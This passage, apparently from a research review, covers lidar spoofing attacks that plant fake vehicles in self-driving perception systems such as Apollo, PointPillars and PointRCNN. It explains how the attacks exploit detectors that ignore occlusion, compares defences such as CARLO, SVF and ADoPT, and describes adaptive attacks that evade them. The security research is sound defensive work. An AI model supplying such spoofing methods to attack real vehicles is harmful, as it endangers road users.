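Cao and colleagues wrote that their results did not directly show how well the attack would work on the road. They had fired the laser only indoors and had not tried the attack on a moving car, which would require aiming precisely at a small moving target. They planned to put a lidar on a real vehicle outdoors, then try drive-by attacks.

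Cao told Communications of the ACM that even a small, portable device would have to be aimed with some minimum precision. In the same report, Paul Newman, founder of the British self-driving software company Oxbotica, called the spoofing an "in principle" attack. That description fits the 2019 evidence, since the team had shown only separately that a laser could put points into a lidar's data, that software could rearrange such points to fool Apollo's detector, and that a false vehicle could make Apollo stop. The team had not yet run all three steps together on a car.

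The attack also required white-box access, which Apollo's public code provides but most companies' software does not.

The authors expected their method to extend to other lidar-based systems and thought other models were likely to be vulnerable, since none had been trained on such patterns. Sun and colleagues tested part of this in 2020. They used Adv-LiDAR to make 20 traces that fooled the newer Apollo 5.0 network, then tried them on PointPillars and PointRCNN. None of the traces produced a false vehicle in the intended position on either model.

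Those traces had been optimised for Apollo, so their failure against the other two detectors does not show that those detectors were safe. An attacker could try to build a separate version for each one, but would have to change the formulas for preprocessing and merging. Sun and colleagues did not know whether PointPillars' processing steps would allow a suitable smooth approximation. They later found a more general weakness in how detectors handle occlusion, which let them create false vehicles without access to the model.

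### Defences proposed in 2019

Cao and colleagues discussed defences in Apollo's software, in the lidar and in the neural network, but did not test them.

They suggested that the software remove ground points, add features to each cell or avoid the flattened grid. Removing the ground would prevent road points from joining a false obstacle, but it would not remove the false points. In the invented cell above, three points would remain, with a mean height of 1.2 m, and the network would still have to recognise that they did not belong to a vehicle.

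Later Apollo code includes a component that separates ground points from the rest, according to a Chinese developer's walkthrough, *apollo自动驾驶-感知-点云地面检测*. The component fits small planes to the road surface and, with the settings described there, labels points less than 0.25 m above those planes as ground. It would label all ten road points in the example this way. The walkthrough's description of the labeling does not establish whether later detectors ignore ground points or whether the change makes spoofing harder.

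For the lidar, they listed a narrower receiving angle and a filter against unwanted wavelengths, either of which could shorten the sensor's range.

Besides random pulse shapes, the team proposed firing the lasers in random groups. Another idea, from earlier work on sensor security, was to switch off the transmitter at random moments while leaving the receiver on. Any pulse that arrived while the transmitter was off would have to come from another source. These measures would add complexity and reduce performance.

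Comparing the lidar with cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors could expose a vehicle that only the lidar detects. Newman favoured this approach and argued that an attacker would need to fake consistent data in two of three sensor types. Cao and colleagues were more cautious, because the method depends on most of the sensors working correctly. Members of the Michigan group attacked camera-lidar fusion in 2021.

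The last proposal was adversarial retraining, which adds attack examples to the network's training data so that it learns to reject them. Sun and colleagues tried a version of this against their own 2020 attack. They inserted two 60-point false vehicles into each KITTI training scan and retrained PointPillars and PointRCNN. The attack success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. Both models also became more than 10% worse at detecting real cars in KITTI's hard category, which the researchers considered unacceptable for a self-driving car.

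## 2020: fake vehicles without knowledge of the model

Adv-LiDAR needed only 60 false points to make Apollo detect a vehicle, although a real car 5 to 8 m ahead returns about 2,000 points in the KITTI scans. Sun and colleagues investigated why so few points were enough and whether other detectors had the same weakness. They concluded that detectors of several designs ignore occlusion, and used this flaw to build a black-box attack.

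The researchers tested one detector from each of the three main families: Apollo 5.0's bird's-eye-view network, the voxel-based PointPillars and the point-wise PointRCNN. The code for all three was public, but the attack did not use it.

### Optimised traces that fooled only Apollo

The 20 Adv-LiDAR traces that fooled Apollo 5.0 all failed on PointPillars and PointRCNN, so they clearly did not transfer well. If the traces were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%.

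A real car returns only a few dozen points when another object partly hides it or when it is far away. The researchers studied these two cases instead of rebuilding Adv-LiDAR for each detector.

### Moving real cars closer

This led to two hypotheses. A model that can detect a partly hidden car should still detect a car when someone moves the same points to a spot just ahead, with nothing in front of them. The same should hold for the points of a distant car.

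To test the first hypothesis, Sun and colleagues randomly picked 100 KITTI scans, each containing a partly hidden car. They ran the three models and recorded the confidence score *s* for each car. They then turned the car's points around the lidar and slid them to a position 5 to 8 m ahead, without changing their height or brightness. After checking that no other object stood between the lidar and the moved points, they ran the models again to get a new score *s′*. The relative change in confidence is

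*e* = |*s′* − *s*| / *s*

For example, if a model's confidence was 0.80 before the move, a change of less than 10% means it stayed between 0.72 and 0.88.

All three models detected all 100 moved cars. Their confidence changed by less than 10% in 99.5% of the 300 results, or all but one or two.

The second test followed the same procedure with 100 cars more than 30 m away. The models again detected all of them, and 99.5% of the confidence scores changed by less than 7.5%.

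These tests involved no laser, and at this stage the researchers did not limit the points to patterns their equipment could produce. But the tests isolated the effect of position well, because only the location of each car's points changed. A few dozen points that were plausible for a car 40 m away, or for one behind a van, were also detected as a car at 6 m.

### Inter-occlusion and intra-occlusion

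Sun and colleagues describe the flaw using two kinds of occlusion. One of them, inter-occlusion, occurs when one object hides part of another. It explains why a car behind a van may return very few points, but not why a car 6 m ahead on an empty road would. If only a narrow strip of a car that close appears in the scan, something nearer must be blocking the rest.

Intra-occlusion occurs when an object's near surface blocks the lidar's beams, which prevents the lidar from recording the object's interior. On a 64-beam lidar with 0.4° between beams, neighbouring rows of points on a car 40 m away are about 28 cm apart. At 6 m, the beams are about 4 cm apart. If an attacker copies the distant car's points to 6 m, about six beams can pass through each gap between the rows and reach whatever lies beyond, whereas the body of a real car would block them.

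The detectors accept these impossible patterns partly because they have to predict a box around a whole vehicle even when the lidar has measured only part of it. In one example, Sun and colleagues took 38 points from a hidden car and moved them to 6 m ahead, where they covered 4.92°, a strip about half a metre wide. A solid surface of that width would return hundreds of points, but all three models still detected a vehicle.

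The researchers suggest that convolutional networks miss inter-occlusion because they respond most strongly to local patterns. A partly hidden car and the object in front of it may be several metres apart in 3D space, so a network can learn to recognise the visible part of the car without learning that the object blocks the rest.

Sun and colleagues attribute the result for distant cars to detectors being designed to be insensitive to location, so that they can recognise a car anywhere on the road. Apollo 5.0 computes six features for each grid cell but leaves out the cell's direction and distance, which the 2019 network received. PointRCNN measures point positions from the centre of each proposed box. They give no similar detail for PointPillars, but its confidence also changed little when they moved the cars.

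Newer evidence supports the idea that detectors rely on small parts of a car's shape. In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, You, Xu and Demetriou (2026) estimated how much each lidar point contributed to detecting cars 5 to 8 m away, then combined the results from many scenes. They studied PointPillars and SECOND, another voxel-based model. Most of the positive contributions came from the edges of the car. This is partly unavoidable because lidar points lie mainly on surfaces, but PointPillars depended especially on the left corner and SECOND on an L-shaped area along the edges.

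In their conference slides, Sun and colleagues wrote that ignoring occlusion "only partially explains" the success of lidar spoofing. The 20 traces that failed to transfer support this. PointPillars and PointRCNN also ignore occlusion, but those traces did not work on them, so Adv-LiDAR probably also exploited something specific to Apollo.

### Building traces that a laser could produce

The team had improved its equipment since 2019 and could now place up to 200 stable points in a VLP-16's point cloud, across 10° instead of 8°. At 6 m, 10° spans only about a metre, so the traces had to imitate part of a car.

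Sun and colleagues made two sets of 100 traces. For one set, they extracted the points of partly hidden cars from KITTI's validation scans. They sorted these cars into 20 groups by number of points, in steps of ten up to 200, and picked five at random from each group.

For the other set, they simulated a lidar scanning a 3D computer model of a car, and varied the car's pose and which parts were hidden from view. An attacker using this method would not have to search recordings for a car with the right number of points.

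The researchers then used software to place the traces 5 to 8 m in front of the car in each road scan and adjusted them to fit the lidar's beams and the spoofing capability.

The attack needed no parameters or outputs from the target model and, unlike Adv-LiDAR, no new calculation for each scene. An attacker could prepare a trace in advance and use it on any road. The attack was "black-box" only with respect to the detector, because the attacker still had to know the lidar's firing pattern to put the points in the right places.

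### Success rates on 15,000 scans

The main evaluation covered all 14,999 scans in KITTI's development and test sets. An attack succeeded if the model detected a vehicle at the target position with confidence above its default threshold.

With more than 60 points, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three models, and the rate levelled off at about 85% with more than 80 points. Computer-generated traces did about as well as those from real cars. Elsewhere in the paper, Sun and colleagues give a success rate of more than 95% at the maximum spoofing capability, which is hard to reconcile with the 85% plateau. Both figures are far above what blind traces achieved on PointPillars and PointRCNN.

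The rate is lower than the 100% in the two earlier tests. One possible reason is that those tests measured changes in confidence for cars the models could already detect, while the researchers chose the attack traces by number of points. Moving the points onto beam directions also slightly changes the shape of the traces.

Real equipment would add further errors, which the team simulated by scaling the coordinates of traces with 60 to 70 points by random factors. The success rate was still around 70% when this moved the points by about 10 cm on average, so the attack does not seem to depend on an exact arrangement of points, although its success rate fell faster on PointRCNN than on the other two models.

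Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, including Cao and Mao, later reproduced the main result in a study led by Duke University, *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). They tested PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR, another bird's-eye-view model, and the success rate was consistently high on all three with 60 or more points. Like the earlier team, they added the points in software, so the study confirms the weakness in the detectors but provides no new evidence about the laser.

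Hallyburton and colleagues also found that a false object may not need to look much like a car. In their own attack, which places false points in line with a real vehicle, random clusters did nearly as well as the patterns of hidden cars. They made this comparison on a camera-lidar model and counted an attack as successful if it worked at any of the distances and point counts they tried. A random cluster alone on the road might not work as well. In 2019, none of the 100 random patterns that Cao and colleagues tried fooled Apollo.

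### Better detectors were easier to fool

Sun and colleagues saved intermediate versions of PointPillars and PointRCNN during training and attacked each one. The attacks succeeded more often as the models became better at detecting real cars. The researchers argued that the models never learned about occlusion during training, so they assigned increasing confidence to shapes that could not exist.

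Part of the increase also has a simpler explanation. An undertrained detector misses many cars, real or fake. As it learns to recognise real cars from a few points, it will accept more good imitations.

In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in nine newer detectors. They added recorded vehicles to scans from the Waymo Open Dataset, 15 to 20 m ahead of the car. When they used the most points and kept the false vehicle fixed on the road, the attack succeeded 32% of the time on CenterPoint, the least accurate model on normal scans, and 50% of the time on PTT, the most accurate. These rates are not comparable with those from 2020 because the false vehicles were farther away and the predicted box had to overlap the intended one by at least 70%.

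The models differed in the number of scans they use as well as in accuracy. PTT uses 32 successive scans, while the basic version of CenterPoint uses one. A version of CenterPoint that uses four scans was fooled 45% of the time, compared with 37% for DSVT, a more accurate model that uses only one. The number of scans, or the way a model combines them, may therefore matter as much as its accuracy.

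Zhang and colleagues suspect that the vulnerability comes from a common training method that copies objects from some scans into others. This gives a model more examples of cars, but the copied cars can break the rules of occlusion, just as spoofed ones do. Their evidence is indirect. When they added a memory of earlier observations to one model, it became more accurate but also somewhat easier to fool in most settings. They took this as a sign that errors building up over time were not the main cause.

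### What adversarial training cost

Ordinary training may teach models to accept impossible cars, so Sun and colleagues tried to correct this by retraining two models on false vehicles. The attack's success rate fell only modestly, and both models became much worse at detecting cars in KITTI's "hard" category.

The hard category contains heavily hidden cars, and the attack traces imitate such cars, so a model that cannot use occlusion to tell them apart has to reject some real cars along with the fake ones. Sun and colleagues took the result as evidence that the existing designs could not learn occlusion correctly. They tried only one set of 100 training traces, so a different training method might do better.

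The team also tried two defences borrowed from image recognition on Apollo 5.0, using 100 validation scans. Feature squeezing, which here smoothed the grid of features, did not reliably remove the false vehicle. ME-Net, which reconstructs the grid from an estimate of its overall structure, removed it but made Apollo miss real obstacles.

### Blind traces and Apollo 5.0

As a baseline, Sun and colleagues also tested blind traces, which worked much better on Apollo 5.0 than on the other two models. The table compares them with the other traces. Its figures for rendered traces are for 60 to 70 points, and its last row combines two patterns produced with the laser.

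| Type of trace | Apollo 5.0 | PointPillars | PointRCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-LiDAR, optimised for Apollo 5.0 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Blind, from hardware | much higher than on the others | low | low |
| Rendered from a car model | above 80% | 83.6% | 88.3% |
| Car-shaped, from hardware | 87.68% | 98.12% | 74.91% |

Sun and colleagues suggested that Apollo was less robust because its flattened grid loses information. This could explain why Apollo did worse than the other two models, but not why it did worse than the earlier Apollo network, which used the same kind of grid and had ignored every blind trace.

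Unlike the newer network, the older one received the direction and distance of each cell. It could in principle have used them to learn that a nearby car should return more points. But Adv-LiDAR still fooled it with 60 points, so the two extra features did not reliably protect it.

The equipment in 2020 could also produce more points. Cao and colleagues used Baidu's scans and the full perception pipeline, while Sun and colleagues used KITTI scans and counted the model's detections. The two networks may have had different training data. Neither team ran the same blind traces through both releases under the same conditions, so the cause of the change remains unknown.

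The comparison between Apollo 5.0 and the other two models is also weaker because only those two were trained on KITTI. Apollo may have detected more fake vehicles because of its design, or because it had not been trained on the dataset used in the test.

Which of the other two models was more vulnerable depends on the measure. At the default thresholds, the 60-point rendered traces fooled PointRCNN slightly more often than PointPillars. The researchers also averaged the success rate over 11 confidence thresholds, each set to detect a different share of real cars. By this measure, PointPillars was generally more vulnerable. They concluded that features from individual points are probably more robust, but they tested only one point-wise model, so this result is tentative.

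Apollo later switched to PointPillars, so that model's weakness is relevant to Baidu's software too, although the success rates from the KITTI-trained version do not apply directly to Apollo.

### Two traces from the laser

The team tested two of the rendered patterns with real hardware. It programmed the equipment to reproduce them, fired the laser at a VLP-16 in the laboratory and recorded the resulting points. One trace had 140 points and the other 47.

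The researchers then added these recordings to the 7,481 scans in KITTI's development set. The success rates were 87.68% on Apollo 5.0, 98.12% on PointPillars and 74.91% on PointRCNN. The researchers did not give separate figures for the two traces. If the two counted equally, each must have succeeded on PointPillars in at least 96% of scans.

The 2020 experiment was more closely tied to the hardware than the 2019 one because the laser itself created a car-like pattern that could fool all three models. In 2019, software had reshaped the points after the laser produced them. The 2020 evidence is still narrow because it includes only two traces, despite the thousands of road scans. A different pair of traces might have given quite different rates or changed the order of the models.

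The main obstacle was that the equipment could control the position of a false point only to within about 10 cm, so the team made just two traces and used software for the large evaluation. On their project page, *The Phantom of LiDAR-based Perception* (2020), Sun, Cao and colleagues answered "Yes and no" when asked whether they had evaluated the attack in the real world.

The researchers did not test the attack on a car because they considered road tests too expensive. They also ran no new driving simulations, and relied on the 2019 results to show how Apollo might react to a fake vehicle.

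## 2020 to 2023: detecting fake vehicles by occlusion and motion

The 2020 attack works because detectors ignore occlusion, so Sun and colleagues used occlusion to detect it. The beams that pass through a fake car hit the road and the objects behind it, so the scan includes points that a real car would have blocked.

The team built two defences on this idea. CARLO (occlusion-aware hierarchy anomaly detection) checks the boxes a detector has already drawn. Sequential view fusion (SVF) changes the detector itself. For both, the researchers assumed that a carmaker could change the software but not the sensor, and that the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

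### The free-space ratio

CARLO's more careful test treats the space between the lidar and each recorded point as free, and the space beyond the point as occluded. It measures how much of a detected box is free:

*f* = free cells in the box / all cells in the box

The software first collects all the beams that could hit the box. These beams fill a frustum, a region that widens with distance from the sensor. The software divides the frustum into cubes 25 cm on a side and marks them all as occluded. It then follows each beam from the sensor to its recorded point and marks every cube along the way as free. A box around a car 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m tall contains about 600 of these cubes.

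With a real car, the beams stop at the near surface, and most of the cubes behind it stay occluded. The ratio is still above zero because the rectangular box contains some air, such as the space above the bonnet. With a fake car, beams cross much of the box.

The ratio also works for a real car behind a van. The van stops most of the beams before they reach the car's box, so the car has few points but its box stays mostly occluded. If an attacker copies those few points to an open stretch of road, the other beams pass through the box and the ratio rises.

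Sun and colleagues measured *f* for the real cars in KITTI's training scans and for 600 newly rendered attack traces. The two sets of values did not overlap, even after the team allowed for errors in the detector's boxes, so a single threshold could separate them.

Following every beam was too slow, because checking one vehicle took about 100 milliseconds on a desktop processor, which is all the time between two of Apollo's scans.

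### The laser-penetration ratio

CARLO's faster test ignores the paths of the beams and only counts where they ended. It sorts the points in the frustum into those in front of the box, inside it and behind it, and computes

*g* = points behind / (points in front + points inside + points behind)

Few beams should get past a solid car, so a high ratio is suspicious. The counts in this table are invented.

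| | In front | Inside | Behind | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car, 6 m ahead | 0 | 1,920 | 80 | 80 / 2,000 = 4% |
| Real car, mostly hidden by a van | 250 | 40 | 10 | 10 / 300 = 3% |
| Fake car, 6 m ahead | 0 | 60 false, 840 from the road | 1,100 | 1,100 / 2,000 = 55% |

The hidden car passes because the points on the van count towards the total. Without them, its ratio would be 20%.

The fake car's ratio is well below 100% because the lidar is on the roof and its beams angle down toward the box. Many of them hit the road within the outline of the box, and those points count as inside it. Sun and colleagues found that ground points like these made the test noisy.

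Errors in the box also affect the ratio. If the detector drew the first car's box too short, so that 400 of the car's own points fell behind it, the ratio would rise from 4% to 24%. When the researchers allowed for such errors, the values for real and fake cars overlapped. The test was fast, however, taking only about 5 milliseconds per box on a graphics card.

### Combining the two tests

CARLO runs the fast test on every box and compares the resulting ratio with two thresholds. It accepts boxes whose ratio is clearly too low for a fake car, rejects those whose ratio is clearly too high for a real car, and runs the slow test only on the boxes in between.

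The average time was about 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle. If the fast test takes 5 milliseconds and the slow one adds 100, about 3.5% of boxes needed the slow test. Twenty vehicles handled one after another would take 170 milliseconds, although the fast test can process several boxes in parallel.

### CARLO's results on KITTI

The team tuned CARLO on KITTI's training scans and measured attack success on the validation and test scans. They used the same recorded and rendered traces as in the attack study, placed 5 to 8 m ahead of the car. With the largest number of points, the attack success rate fell from more than 95% to below 9.5% on all three detectors. The mean rate over different numbers of points fell to about 5.5%. The remaining successes came from boxes that fitted the fake car badly. The researchers thought an attacker would find these errors hard to exploit because they occurred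 at random.

CARLO also reduced the success rate of Adv-LiDAR, the white-box attack from 2019, from more than 95% to below 5% on Apollo 5.0. Adv-LiDAR tends to lift its points slightly, which separates them from their surroundings and makes them easier to detect.

CARLO caught about 95% of the fake vehicles the detectors reported (its recall), and at least 99.5% of the objects it rejected were fake (its precision). Sun and colleagues checked the real objects it had rejected by hand and found that all of them were vehicles at least 40 m away.

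CARLO's precision depends on how common fake cars are, and the researchers had added one to every scan. At that rate, one mistake per 200 rejections means CARLO wrongly rejects roughly one real car per 200 scans, or one every 20 seconds at ten scans a second. On an ordinary road with no attacker, nearly everything CARLO rejected would be either a real object or a false detection by the detector.

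CARLO slightly improved PointPillars on KITTI because it also removed false detections that no attack had caused, such as a flower bed that the model had mistaken for a vehicle.

### Sequential view fusion

CARLO leaves the detector's weakness in place and corrects its output. Sun and colleagues also tried to build a detector that would learn about occlusion for itself, using the scene as it looks from the sensor. For a point at (*x*, *y*, *z*), the column and row in this front view are

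column = ⌊arctan(*y* / *x*) / Δ*θ*⌋

row = ⌊arctan(*z* / √(*x*² + *y*²)) / Δ*φ*⌋

where Δ*θ* and Δ*φ* are the horizontal and vertical angles between neighbouring beams, and the brackets mean rounding down.

In this view, a partly hidden car and the van in front of it appear next to each other, so a network that detects local patterns can process both together. A sparse fake car also looks wrong, because its points are scattered among background points instead of forming a solid patch.

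Detectors that use only the front view are less accurate, since objects change size with distance and overlap one another. Other researchers had combined the front view with a view from above or a 3D grid. Sun and colleagues rebuilt two such designs, MV3D and MVF, on PointPillars. Both detected real cars about as well as PointPillars or better, but the attack fooled them just as often.

To find out why, the team set all the front-view features to zero. Accuracy fell only a little, so the models had hardly been using them. These designs process the two views in similar branches and then stack or average the results. After training, their decisions depended mainly on the view from above, or the 3D grid.

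SVF puts the front view first:

1. A segmentation network examines the front view and gives each point a probability of belonging to a vehicle.
2. The software attaches this score to the point's position and brightness.
3. An ordinary 3D detector, such as PointPillars or PointRCNN, receives the points with their scores and draws the boxes.

Each point reaches the detector with a score already assigned from the front view, so the detector can no longer learn from position alone. When the researchers removed the scores from a trained SVF model, its accuracy fell more than that of the earlier fusion models had.

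The table gives the mean attack success rate and KITTI's average precision for cars of moderate difficulty. Average precision combines how many real cars a model finds with how many of its detections are correct.

| | Mean attack success | PointPillars, average precision | PointRCNN, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | about 80% | 76.87% | 78.58% |
| CARLO | 5.5% | 78.60% | 78.61% |
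| SVF | 2.3% | 74.12% | 76.56% |

SVF stopped more attacks than CARLO but reduced accuracy by between two and three percentage points on cars of moderate difficulty, and by less than one point on easy ones. Sun and colleagues attributed the loss to a mismatch between the segmentation scores in training and in validation, and thought better training could make up for it. SVF also requires a carmaker to retrain its detector, while CARLO can be added to an existing one.

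### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence that does well against old attacks can still fail against a new one designed to evade it. Sun and colleagues tested both systems against such adaptive attacks.

Against CARLO, they reasoned that an attacker might lower the free-space ratio by making the detector draw a smaller box. They took the Adv-LiDAR loss *L*, added the volume *V* of the predicted box, and searched for the rotation *θ* and shift *τ* that would

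minimise *L* + *λV*

where *λ* sets how much the size of the box matters. The attack failed. The researchers' explanation was that turning and sliding a whole pattern barely changes the size of its box.

The test covered only a narrow range of attacks. Like the 2019 search, this one could move the pattern only as a unit, and it targeted only the size of the box. An attacker could also try to lower *g* directly, since a box that passes CARLO's fast test never reaches the slow one, but this search did not try that.

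The adaptive attack on SVF had the same restriction. It rotated and shifted a pattern to raise the pattern's average score in the segmentation network. No pattern reached 0.2, while real vehicles averaged about 0.73. The published objective contains only the segmentation score, although a successful attack would also have to fool the 3D detector. The original Adv-LiDAR patterns scored below 0.08, but the team did not test them against a complete version of Apollo using SVF, which would have required retraining Apollo's network.

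Two simple searches failed in these experiments, but the results reveal little about an attacker who can shape a pattern point by point. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that stronger attacks might break both defences.

They also conceded that if an attacker could inject around 1,500 points arranged like those from a real vehicle, "there is arguably no way to distinguish them at the model level". In that case, they wrote, braking would be the safer choice.

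As the number of false points rises, the maximum penetration ratio, *g*, falls, and the fake car starts to block the background in the data as a real one would. Suppose 2,000 beams point at the box and the lidar keeps one echo per beam. If 1,500 of those echoes are false points inside the box, at most 500 can come from behind it, so *g* cannot exceed 25%.

Newer equipment has passed that number. Sato and colleagues exceeded 6,000 points on a VLP-16, and Zhang and colleagues cite another system that can place up to 4,200 points in any shape. The number of points is no longer the limiting factor on at least some sensors, although the points still have to land in the right places.

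### Re-tests of CARLO and SVF

Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt both defences from the published descriptions because no source code was available. Cao and Mao took part in the study, so it is only partly independent. The researchers confirmed that CARLO and SVF greatly reduce attack success when the fake car is 5 to 8 m away.

They then moved the fake car to 30 m. With 200 false points, CARLO was barely better than random guessing at telling real cars from fake ones. Fewer beams reach a box at that distance, but the attacker can still place just as many points in it. If 100 genuine beams pass through a box that contains 200 false points and no real car, *g* is 33%, compared with 55% for the nearby fake in the earlier example.

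A fake car 30 m away is less urgent than one at 5 m, but the attacker can move it closer with each scan. Hallyburton and colleagues showed a fake car that started at 40 m and evaded CARLO until it was close to the real one. By then, the tracking software would already have recorded an approaching object.

In the same study, the researchers made CARLO reject real vehicles by adding 200 random points behind them. CARLO rejects an object when too many points lie behind it, and the added points made it reject more than 40% of the targeted vehicles at 50 m. A real car with 50 points of its own and 200 false ones behind it has a ratio of 80%. The nearby real car in the table would reach only 13%, because it has 1,920 points of its own.

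An attacker could use CARLO to hide a vehicle that the unprotected detector would have found. Hallyburton and colleagues also designed a frustum attack, which places false points in line with a real vehicle. This attack evaded both CARLO and SVF in most cases.

CARLO also has trouble with small objects. In *Shadow-Catcher* (2020), researchers at Imperial College London applied it to pedestrians, which Sun and colleagues had not done. The penetration ratios of real pedestrians and 200 fake ones overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8. The free-space test did not help either. The team placed 60 recorded pedestrians 6 m ahead, first with all their points and then with only 60 points each. Most had a free-space ratio of zero both times, because a person's bounding box is so small that even a few points leave little free space to measure.

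The most critical re-test came from Fudan University. In *Exorcising "Wraith"* (2023), Xiao, Pan and colleagues attacked PointPillars, PointRCNN and the newer PV-RCNN by adding up to 200 points to KITTI scans. They compared several existing defences with their own, a small network that divides a detected object into columns 1 m wide and checks whether each column looks like part of a real object. The network also receives the distance of every point, so it can learn how dense the points on a real car should be at that range. If too few columns pass, the software deletes the object.

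With a similar loss of accuracy, this method removed at least 70% of the fake cars in most cases. The best of the earlier defences, which included CARLO's two tests, removed fewer than 30%. CARLO did better against the 2020 attack it was designed for than against the others.

This result is hard to compare with the 95% recall that Sun and colleagues reported. The Fudan team ran CARLO's two tests separately, with fixed thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and never tested the combination. The invented fake car, at 55%, would pass the test even at the lowest threshold. The team also defined free space by whether a cell contains points, instead of following the beams. The inside of a real car contains no points even though no beam has crossed it, so the two definitions can give different results.

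In the same tests, CARLO reduced accuracy on normal scans, by up to 4.4 percentage points for PointPillars and by well under one point with the best settings. It also increased the processing time per scan from 0.06 seconds to 0.5 seconds with the penetration test and 2.5 seconds with the free-space test. These times cover whole scans on different hardware, so they do not directly contradict the 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle, but they do show that CARLO's speed depends heavily on the implementation.

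Xiao and colleagues defend deleting suspicious objects even if this sometimes removes a real one. At 30 frames a second, a typical camera-based tracker accepts an object after it has appeared in six frames (0.2 seconds) and drops it after it has been missing for 60 (2 seconds). The tracker would therefore keep a real object despite occasional errors, but would drop it if an attacker kept triggering CARLO for longer than two seconds.

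The Fudan team did not test SVF against attacks because doing so would have required retraining each detector. The evidence for SVF therefore comes mainly from Sun and colleagues and from the rebuilt version that Hallyburton and colleagues tested. Neither defence addresses the opposite attack, which erases a real obstacle. *You Can't See Me* (2022) reports that CARLO does not stop this attack and causes additional missed detections.

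### Objects with no past

All of these tests examine one scan at a time. Comparing successive scans may also expose a fake car, because it can appear suddenly, while a real car 6 m ahead was usually nearby a tenth of a second earlier.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes a method called 3D-TC2. One network uses recent scans to predict which cells of a top-down map should now contain vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians. An ordinary detector draws boxes on the current scan. If most of the cells under a "vehicle" box were predicted to be empty background, the software reports an attack.

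The researchers added a fake object about 8 m ahead in 362 scans from nuScenes, a public driving dataset recorded with a 32-beam lidar. The method caught more than 98% of the fake cars and could run 41 times a second. But it depends on the detector's bounding boxes, which are less reliable for small objects.

The Michigan group's later method, ADoPT (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023), compares the lidar points themselves rather than boxes. The software takes the previous ten scans, which cover one second, and estimates how each point has moved. It then uses these estimates to move the old points to where they should be now, which gives a dense picture of what the lidar is expected to record.

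It then adds the new scan and groups nearby points into clusters. The software removes any cluster that contains old points, which leaves only clusters made entirely of new points. If enough remains, it reports an attack.

The difficult step is estimating the movement when some of the points are fake. The software does this by minimising

*L* = *αL*₁ + *βL*₂

*L*₁ measures how far the moved points of one scan lie from the nearest points of the next. Used alone, it can shift real points towards a nearby fake car, because moving them there reduces the distance. *L*₂ penalizes points in the same cluster that move differently. This keeps each object together, so that some of a real car's points cannot shift to a fake one. The researchers gave *L*₂ twice the weight of *L*₁.

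Cho and colleagues tested ADoPT on nuScenes against dense fakes of up to 200 points and sparse fakes of up to 64. They also ran CARLO and 3D-TC2, both with PointPillars as the detector. False alarms are the share of normal scans that a method reported as attacked, and the other rows give the share of attacked scans it caught.

| | CARLO | 3D-TC2 | ADoPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, dense test | 47.2% | 20.7% | 4.5% |
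| Dense fake car | 48.0% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Dense fake cyclist | 49.4% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Dense fake pedestrian | 48.0% | 56.9% | 95.2% |
| False alarms, sparse test | 47.9% | 16.6% | 9.3% |
| Sparse fake car | 54.4% | 53.5% | 85.4% |

ADoPT's main advantage was with pedestrians and sparse fakes. For a dense fake car, 3D-TC2 did slightly better but raised far more false alarms.

CARLO flagged almost the same share of normal scans as attacked ones, so its alarms were of little use in detecting attacks. Part of the reason may be the counting method, which treats a whole scan as a false alarm if a single box is wrong. The 32-beam lidar also gives CARLO fewer beams to work with than KITTI's 64-beam sensor.

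In the sparse test, Cho and colleagues found that the attack itself succeeded less than 21% of the time. CARLO examines only the boxes that a detector draws, so it had no fake box to reject in most of those scans. That cannot explain CARLO's result in the dense test, where the attack succeeded 96% to 97% of the time. The group blamed that result on boxes that fitted poorly or contained no real object. This comparison also comes from Michigan, so it is not an independent check on either CARLO or ADoPT.

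ADoPT is not ready for use in a moving car. It took 2.1 seconds to process a scan, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 29 m. A faster version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the original detection accuracy, but the car would still travel almost 10 m in that time, and a front-near obstacle is only 5 to 8 m away. Even at the lower false-alarm rate of 4.5%, software that checked ten scans a second would raise a false alarm about every two seconds.

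In most of the attacks the detector missed, the fake object touched a real one, so the two formed a single cluster. Cho and colleagues considered these misses less dangerous because the car has to avoid the real object anyway.

A bigger limitation is that each fake appeared in only one scan. If an attacker keeps the laser on, the fake car's points after the first scan can be matched to points from earlier scans. The researchers suggest deleting the false points as soon as ADoPT finds them, so that they never enter its record of earlier scans. This would work only if ADoPT caught the fake at once, and the researchers did not test the suggestion. They also did not test a fake that starts far away and approaches gradually, as in the attack that evaded CARLO.

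### Has anyone adopted these checks?

In 2020 Sun and colleagues wrote that no open-source driving platform had a physical check of this kind, and cited Apollo and Autoware. None of the later studies reports that Baidu or any other company has added CARLO, SVF or ADoPT to its software.

The closest thing to adoption is an experiment in which Xiao and colleagues added their own defence to Apollo 6.0.0 and ran it in a driving simulator. The defence reduced the 2020 attack's success rate from 53.66% to zero and added about 9 milliseconds to each detection. In 15 simulated drives with a fake car, the unprotected software braked sharply in two and the protected software in none.

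This shows that a check can be added to Apollo without slowing it much. It also shows that the public 6.0.0 release had no effective defence of its own against this attack, at least in simulation. The experiment does not cover the versions Baidu has released since.

It is harder to tell whether deployed cars check for occlusion or motion. Apollo's disclaimer mentions extra security defences in commercial vehicles but does not say whether they include either check. A company could also have built a similar check without publishing it.

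*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), a study of attacks on the software that works out a vehicle's position from lidar scans, points out that CARLO, 3D-TC2 and ADoPT protect object detection but not localisation.

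## 2021: a printed object that camera and lidar both miss

CARLO, SVF and ADoPT check only the lidar data for signs of an attack. A car can also compare its sensors. Camera-lidar fusion combines camera and lidar detections, or their intermediate features, into one list of obstacles. As a defence, it depends on the assumption that an attacker cannot fool every sensor at once.

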